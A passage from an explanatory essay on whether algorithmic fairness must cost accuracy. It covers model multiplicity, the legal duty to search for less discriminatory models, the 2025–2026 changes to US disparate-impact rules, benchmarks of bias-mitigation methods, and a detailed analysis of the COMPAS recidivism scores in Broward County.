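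In El Salvador, a one-point loss of precision would mean missing 100 more pupils who needed help and selecting 100 more who didn't. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all pupils classified correctly, would fall by less than 0.1 points, because there are about 300,000 pupils in all.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss is small because such programmes select few people. Many candidates on either side of a high threshold have the need, so exchanging some for others changes little. Suppose the jail programme had to replace 40 white people with 40 non-white people. If those dropped had a 42% chance of returning to jail and those added had a 40% chance, the expected loss would be 0.8 correct selections out of 500, or 0.16 percentage points of precision. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where a programme can help more people, or where the records are much less informative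 about one group.

This result is evidence that accuracy and fairness are at least approximately independent in practice, but not that models can improve on both. If the scores are reliable, a single threshold already gives the highest expected precision, so separate thresholds can only match or lower it. Accuracy also hardly changed with Siamese training.

Separate thresholds can also be unlawful. According to *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025), the common reading of US equal credit law forbids lenders to use different models for different groups. Under that reading, a lender would need a single model that treats the groups more equally.

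### Equally accurate models

A model that improves on both accuracy and fairness may well exist, because many different models can be equally accurate. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. One model wrongly refuses 20 women and wrongly approves 20 men. Another wrongly refuses ten women and ten men, and wrongly approves ten of each. Both are 80% accurate, but the first approves 30% of the women and 70% of the men, while the second approves 50% of each.

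Researchers call this model multiplicity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, count two models as equivalent if their performance on test data differs by at most a small margin, ε. They argue that developers already try many sets of features and settings when looking for the most accurate model, so comparing the candidates' approval rates by group as well would add little work. The developer could then choose the least discriminatory of the accurate models.

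They build a legal argument on this. Since a Supreme Court decision of 1971, American courts have recognised "disparate impact", in which a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another. A case has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that the practice has an unequal effect.
2. The company shows that it has a legitimate business reason for the practice.
3. The person suing can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the same purpose with a less unequal effect.

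The third step is hard for someone who has no access to the company's data or models. Black and colleagues want courts to consider alternatives at the second step, so that a company can't call its model necessary unless it has made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one. They cite court decisions from the 1970s that took a similar approach.

Their main real example is Upstart, an online lender that agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's input features, along with various settings, and found several models with smaller gaps. It treated a model as equivalent if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original model's performance. Upstart objected that the alternatives would reduce accuracy too much. Whether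 they involved a trade-off therefore depended on whose value of ε was used, and the two sides never agreed on a test.

Black and colleagues go too far when they say that multiplicity in many cases "guarantees" a less discriminatory model. There may be countless ways to distribute the same number of errors, but a lender can use only those that its records allow. Black and colleagues do acknowledge that a large reduction isn't certain, especially if the original model makes few errors. Rodolfa and colleagues' results also give reason for caution. In the jail task, all the uncorrected models they tried had significant disparities, so choosing among them would not have removed the disparities.

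A firm also has to decide when to stop searching, since the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that the firm keep training models as long as it can expect a large enough reduction in disparity. The paper provides a statistical procedure the firm can use to show that it has searched enough.

### The disparate-impact rule in 2025 and 2026

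By the end of 2024, a range of federal and state regulators had told firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, followed with a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removes the "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact, which had been in Regulation B since 1977. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover unintentional effects. In August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also stopped enforcing disparate-impact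 claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Black and colleagues had suggested that the FTC could require firms to search for better models.

The accounting firm KPMG (2026) notes that the CFPB's rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact unchanged, so mortgage lenders can still face claims that a car-loan company may no longer face under federal law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into statute in 1991, so an agency can decline to enforce it but can't repeal it.

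The courts may also restore the credit rule. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls it the second such case. The rulings can affect who has to look for better models, but not whether those models exist.

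### Comparisons of bias-correction methods

Large comparisons suggest that methods designed to correct bias often fail to improve both accuracy and fairness, which counts against the view that most models could easily improve on both.

In 2021, Max Hort and colleagues introduced Fairea, a benchmark that tests whether methods for making models fairer are worth using. Anyone can shrink the gap between groups by damaging a model's predictions, so Fairea does this to set a baseline. It replaces a random 10% of the predictions with the same answer for everyone, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, when no gap is left. Plotting the accuracy and fairness of these damaged models gives a line, and a useful method should do better than that line.

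The lender in the first section is 75% accurate, with a 20-point gap in approval rates. If it approved everyone, it would be 60% accurate with no gap. Replacing a random half of its decisions with approvals would make it 67.5% accurate, with a 10-point gap. A method that halves the gap therefore beats this baseline if accuracy stays above 67.5%.

*Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) describes the five possible verdicts. A method is "win-win" if it improves both accuracy and fairness, "lose-lose" if it worsens both, and "inverted" if it improves accuracy but reduces fairness. If it improves fairness but reduces accuracy, it is "good" when its result falls above the line and "bad" when it falls below.

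Hort and colleagues tested 12 bias mitigation methods. Accuracy and fairness both got worse in 34% of cases, and in another 15% the trade-off was worse than randomly altering the model's predictions would have produced. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used Fairea to compare 17 methods on eight tasks, with 11 measures of performance and four of fairness. The methods significantly reduced performance in 53% of scenarios and significantly improved fairness in only 46%. Both got worse in 25%. No method beat the others in more than 30% of scenarios.

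A method that makes both scores worse is a bad method for that task, but its failure doesn't prove that the original model was on the frontier. A method could also be rated "good" for beating Fairea's line and still be far from the frontier. With the lender's base rates, the theorems allow up to 80% accuracy at equal approval rates, but the baseline there is only 60%. The comparisons are still evidence against the idea that joint gains are easy to get from the same data, whereas the gains in the property tax study came from additional data.

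More recent work suggests that part of the accuracy loss comes from the technique used to make a classifier fairer. Changing thresholds after training takes little computation, but it often loses more accuracy than building fairness into the training. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, prove that adjusting thresholds works better when more people are close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. They therefore train a network to represent people in a way that puts them near this boundary. In their experiments, the method consistently lost less accuracy than ordinary threshold adjustment and was competitive with methods that need retraining for every new level of fairness.

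### Finding out whether a model is below the frontier

A direct approach is to calculate the frontier and measure a model's distance from it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, by Wang, He and colleagues, does this for a fixed distribution of data and uses the result to divide discrimination into two parts. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the data, and even the best classifier can't avoid it without losing accuracy. Epistemic discrimination comes from how people built the model, and its size is the model's distance from the frontier.

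The difficult part of the calculation is working out which confusion matrices a classifier could achieve with the available features. With two groups and yes-or-no predictions, the matrices contain only eight rates, and a computer can quickly find the eight that give the highest accuracy under a fairness rule. But unless the program considers only achievable combinations of rates, the answer under equalized odds will always be perfect prediction, which satisfies the rule but is impossible with most real records.

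Wang, He and colleagues found that the best existing fairness methods came close to the frontier on standard tabular datasets. This is evidence against the view that most models have much to gain, although researchers have worked on these datasets for years and a county assessor's model has had no such attention. The finding is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, since the best methods can do well while the typical one does badly. A model with no epistemic discrimination can still improve if its owner collects new features.

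Nobody knows the true distribution of the data, so Fallah and colleagues study what happens when a designer has to estimate a model from a limited sample. They use linear regression with one model for two groups, and measure fairness by the difference between the groups' errors. The designer aims for a point on the frontier by choosing how much weight to give each group's error. On average, a model trained on limited data misses that point and has a higher weighted error. Their bound on how far it misses shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data.

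In this sense, almost every real model is below the frontier, and it is useful to ask how far below. Sampling error can also raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so a lender that meant to weight women and men equally may end up with a model that favours one of them. Fallah and colleagues work out how to divide a limited data budget between the groups. If the groups' outcomes depend on their features in very different ways, and the designer doesn't already know how those features are distributed, the samples should be similar in size, even if the designer cares more about one group.

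Another approach is to look for a single better model without calculating the frontier. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical test of whether an algorithm can be made fairer without becoming less accurate. They applied it to a healthcare algorithm known for its racial bias and concluded that it could. Such a test has to account for luck, because a lender that tries a thousand models will probably find one that looks fairer and equally accurate on the data used for the search. The lender needs to check that model on data that played no part in choosing it.

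A lender that finds a fairer and more accurate model, and confirms the improvement on new data, has shown that its original model was below the frontier. A failed search doesn't show that the original was on the frontier, because the lender may have searched badly or had too little data to detect a small improvement.

### Gains from a weak baseline

A model below the frontier can become both more accurate and fairer, even if the trade-off at the frontier is steep. Joint gains are likely when the starting model is weak, because almost any useful information will correct some errors in every group. Smith and colleagues accept this, and say that trade-offs might appear if counties greatly improved their current assessments.

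Model C in the earlier table makes the best possible predictions from its data, with a squared error of 0.20 and a log coefficient of −0.20. An assessor with no more data could still make the tax proportional by moving every prediction 25% further from the average. This would raise the log coefficient to zero, but it would also raise the squared error to 0.25. Replacing model A with model C improves both scores, but removing the remaining regressivity from C makes its predictions worse.

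## The disagreement applied to recidivism prediction

Researchers on every side of this disagreement have analysed the same criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The county uses COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. People who agree on nearly all the figures still disagree about whether the score is fair.

### ProPublica and Northpointe

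COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and 1 to 4 count as low risk. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending and used a new arrest within two years as the label. Their published counts give these percentages:

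| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Score above 4 | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| People with scores above 4 who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| People with low scores who had a new arrest | 35% | 29% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

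A positive prediction counts against the person here, unlike in the lending examples. ProPublica's main complaint was that, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk.

Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, defended it by a different standard, predictive parity, which requires a given score to mean the same risk for both groups (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025, *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*). *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that COMPAS roughly meets this standard. Among people with a score of 7, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants were arrested again. Because the base rates differ (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants), an imperfect score can't meet both Northpointe's standard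 and ProPublica's.

The two-year figures need some caution. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many people with new arrests when it built the two-year data files. This important error inflates the base rates and affects the predictive values, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

### The price of three fairness rules

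Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much public safety a county would lose by making its decisions fairer. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and a narrower label, a new arrest for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own model without race as an input. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73).

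Every rule they tested had to detain 30% of defendants. The safest rule sets one risk threshold for everybody. They compared it with the safest rule under each of three requirements:

- **Statistical parity**, their name for demographic parity, requires equal detention rates for Black and white defendants.
- **Predictive equality** requires equal false positive rates.
- **Conditional statistical parity** requires equal detention rates among people with a similar number of prior convictions.

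The first two columns below give their results. The last two are rough conversions, assuming 16% of defendants would be arrested for a new violent crime, as in ProPublica's violent-crime sample.

| Requirement | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Such detainees per 1,000 defendants | Extra people with a violent arrest per 1,000 defendants |
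|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% | 51 | 5 |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% | 42 | 4 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% | 30 | 2 |

Conditional parity reduces public safety the least because it allows any racial difference in detention rates that comes from prior convictions. Without a fairness requirement, the single threshold detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who are not later arrested for a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

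### Choosing a criterion

Someone who scored accuracy and fairness separately, using the counterpart test, would find nothing wrong with COMPAS, because it doesn't take race as an input. In ProPublica's regression, however, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a score above 4 than white defendants of the same sex and age band with the same number of prior offences, charge level and later record. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, applied causal methods to the data and concluded that race causes higher scores, presumably through COMPAS's other inputs.

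People who think accuracy is part of fairness disagree about this case. Hedden and Long think fairness requires calibration but not equal error rates, which is close to Northpointe's position. Hellman would compare each group's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate, which is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, and treat the difference as a reason to investigate.

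Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who argue that fairness constraints reduce public safety, note that a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard. With separate thresholds, a court could release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one, and American judges would probably apply their strictest constitutional test to such a rule. But the researchers add that a calibrated tool can discriminate even when base rates are equal. Suppose 20% of each race reoffend, and a county detains anyone with a risk above 30%. Its tool could give every white defendant a risk of 20% and Black defendants risks of 10%, 20% or 40%, and still be calibrated. The county would then detain only Black defendants.

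COMPAS also meets Northpointe's own criterion less well than it first seemed. Han and colleagues followed 8,690 defendants for up to 39 months after their release. In the low-risk group, police rearrested 23% of Black defendants and 17% of white ones. After the researchers adjusted for the characteristics in the records, Black defendants' rate of new arrests was still 25% higher. A gap also remained among people with identical scores. It became statistically detectable after about nine months, though it may have begun earlier. The researchers found no such gap in the medium-risk and high-risk groups.

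Low scores therefore understate the risk for Black defendants by Northpointe's standard. Correcting them would require raising some Black defendants' scores, which would tend to widen the gap in false positives that ProPublica objected to. More data can be used to measure how far COMPAS meets each criterion, but can't determine which one a court should require. A legislature could settle that for practical purposes by specifying what the score is for and which mistakes matter most, though people could still think it had chosen badly.

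### Rearrest and reoffending

Both ProPublica and Northpointe judged COMPAS by new arrests, but a court wants to know about new crimes. People who think biased labels explain why fairness appears to reduce accuracy believe this difference undermines the whole comparison. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests of Black people for the same conduct. They consider the problem smaller for violent crime, partly because the racial mix of people arrested for it resembles the mix of offenders that victims report.

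*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang et al., 2021) analyzed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, each of whom was Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of the cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was large for robbery and assault and small for murder and rape.

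Much of the overall 14-point gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders came from differences between places. In Memphis, 89% of people who committed simple assault were Black, and police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In Nashville, 57% were Black, and the arrest rate was 54%. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The overall gap is therefore a poor guide to bias in the COMPAS data, which come from a single county, Broward, in Florida, a state that wasn't among the 16 studied. The study also covers only crimes that police knew about.

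Police often go looking for drug and traffic offences, however, and Fogliato and colleagues cite ample research showing that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for them. ProPublica left out traffic tickets, but its main label still covers many minor offences, so it is more open to racial bias in arrests than the violent-crime label that Corbett-Davies and colleagues used.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that fairness constraints can correct distortions in rearrest data, and that a fairer system could also be better at predicting violent crime. In reply to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, they write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. That is hard to check for crime in general, but for violent crime, victims' reports provide evidence that doesn't depend on arrests, and they roughly match the arrest figures. The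 argument is therefore stronger against ProPublica's general recidivism label than against the estimates in the table above.

Some researchers have changed the label. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses a new conviction within three years, to limit the effect of bias in arrest data. This excludes arrests that don't lead to a conviction, but it still misses people who reoffend without being caught. A better test would be to interview a sample of released defendants in confidence and compare the crimes they admit to with their arrests, separately for each race. If equally active offenders of different races had very different chances of arrest, the label would need correcting before anyone could measure how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer.

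### Four defendants

Four invented defendants, one in each cell of the fairness confusion matrix, show how much can depend on the label. Changing only a defendant's race can't change a COMPAS score, so suppose the evaluator gives each defendant a counterpart of another race, with the arrest record the defendant would probably have had if policed as that group is.

| Defendant | Rating | Counterpart's rating | New arrest? | Kind of prediction |
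|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, aged 22, with four convictions for assault | High | High | Yes | True fair |
| B, aged 30, with three arrests for drug possession | High | Low | Yes | True biased |
| C, aged 48, with no record | Low | Low | Yes | False fair |
| D, aged 27, with a record like B's | High | Low | No | False biased |

Suppose that B's new arrest was a case of mistaken identity and prosecutors dropped the charge. A and C had each committed a new crime, but B and D had not. If the label is reoffending instead of rearrest, B's high rating is wrong, and B moves from true biased to false biased. The other three don't change category. The tool's accuracy falls from 50% to 25%, while the share of fair predictions stays at 50%.

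Giving B the counterpart's low rating would therefore count as an error in the arrest records, even though the prediction would be correct. Conversely, if a defendant reoffended without being arrested, a correct high rating would look like a false positive.

### Simple models, lay people and the frontier

If COMPAS is well below the fairness-accuracy frontier, the county might be able to improve both properties without settling the argument about costs. Dressel and Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) gave reasons to doubt that COMPAS was a strong predictor. They showed people online short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. A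 simple model using only age and number of prior convictions also did about as well as COMPAS.

Equivant, formerly Northpointe, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of these are not used to predict risk. It also criticised them for not testing their model on an independent sample. The first objection suggests that COMPAS is simpler than they described, but not that it is more accurate.

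The comparison gives little reason to think a county could easily gain on both properties. The lay people made the same kind of unequal mistakes as COMPAS. Both had false positive rates close to 40% for Black defendants and below 30% for white ones, according to Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* Matching a tool with two features also shows only that the tool uses its other information poorly or that this information adds little. Age has such a strong influence that *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) raises the question of whether recidivism models do more than flag young defendants.

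Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got a similar result on the same data. People were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a new statistical model 68%. But people did worse than the algorithms on three other datasets, especially when they weren't told after each answer whether they were right. For violent crime in Broward, COMPAS was 89% accurate, against 60% for people without feedback. However, only 11% of these defendants had a new violent arrest, so a rule that predicted no violence from anyone would also be 89% accurate.

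Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well each method ranked people by risk. In data from a southwestern state, where the label was a return to prison, they gave human participants and a new model ten extra facts about each person, such as employment and substance use. The half of the group that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who went back to prison. The figure was 74% for LSI-R, an established risk score, and 80% for the new model. So at least one tool in use could have been more accurate, although Lin and colleagues didn't test whether the new model was fairer.

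The Broward evidence suggests that COMPAS is somewhat below the frontier. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' model ranked defendants a little better, but with a single threshold its false positive rate was more than twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Searching among equally accurate models might narrow the gap. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) finds that nearly optimal models for the COMPAS data can differ in fairness. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) extends the search for less discriminatory models to several groups at once and studies RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009.

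New information could improve the predictions too, but it might make their errors less equal. Han and colleagues suggest that the gap among low-risk defendants may come from things COMPAS doesn't capture, such as unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release. A tool that included these might predict new arrests better by giving some Black defendants higher scores. The county could also use this information to offer people housing or help finding work, which might reduce reoffending. Different levels of policing after release could also explain the gap, in which case the tool would be getting better at predicting police activity.

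To find out how far COMPAS is from the frontier, researchers would first have to agree on a label and a fairness criterion. They would then need to search for the best achievable models with Broward's existing features, repeat the search with new features, and test the resulting models on later defendants.

### Who bears the errors

COMPAS is about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. But 22% of all Black defendants had a score above 4 and no new arrest, compared with 14% of white defendants. Among white defendants, 19% had a low score and a new arrest, compared with 14% of Black defendants. Black defendants were therefore more likely to get a mistakenly high score, which can lead to a loss of freedom, while white defendants were more likely to benefit from a mistakenly low one.

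The other kind of error, releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime, harms victims. Corbett-Davies and colleagues weigh the two kinds of error with a constant, c, which is the number of violent crimes that detaining one person must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. If c is 0.2, detention is worthwhile only for someone with at least a 20% chance of committing a violent crime. A lower c justifies detaining more people. Setting separate thresholds for different groups implies a different c for each group. In one of the paper's illustrations, a court detains Black defendants at a risk of 20% and white defendants at 10%, so it requires twice the expected public safety benefit to jail a Black defendant.

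Under statistical parity, detention in Broward would fall from 40% to 30% for Black defendants and rise from 18% to 30% for white defendants. The newly detained white defendants would have relatively low risk scores. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, the offender and victim were of the same race in at least four fifths of cases for most kinds of violent crime, though the share was lower for rape and robbery by Black offenders. If Broward is similar, Black residents would benefit from fewer detentions but also suffer much of the additional violence under this policy.

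By the same rough calculation as before, even the safest rule detains 300 of every 1,000 people, about 200 of whom would have had no violent arrest in the next two years. Those who attribute the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness to biased labels would add that some of the predicted danger may be an effect of policing. Mayson argues that if the state can't measure a risk without racial distortion, that risk can't justify coercion. On that view, adjusting the thresholds is the wrong remedy, because the court shouldn't detain people based on such a score.

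Better evidence could narrow the dispute over how much harm detention and release cause. A county could measure what detention does to people's jobs, families and later offending, and compare this with the harm from crimes by people it releases. The Broward analysis includes none of this. It counts all violent crimes as equally harmful, and all detentions as equally harmful. Even with better evidence, someone would still have to decide how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one violent crime.

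The county can also make mistakes less harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. A false positive would then mean unnecessary appointments instead of unnecessary time in jail, although supervision might prevent fewer crimes. They also suggest raising the threshold for everyone, which would reduce wrongful detentions in both groups but leave a larger number of dangerous people free.
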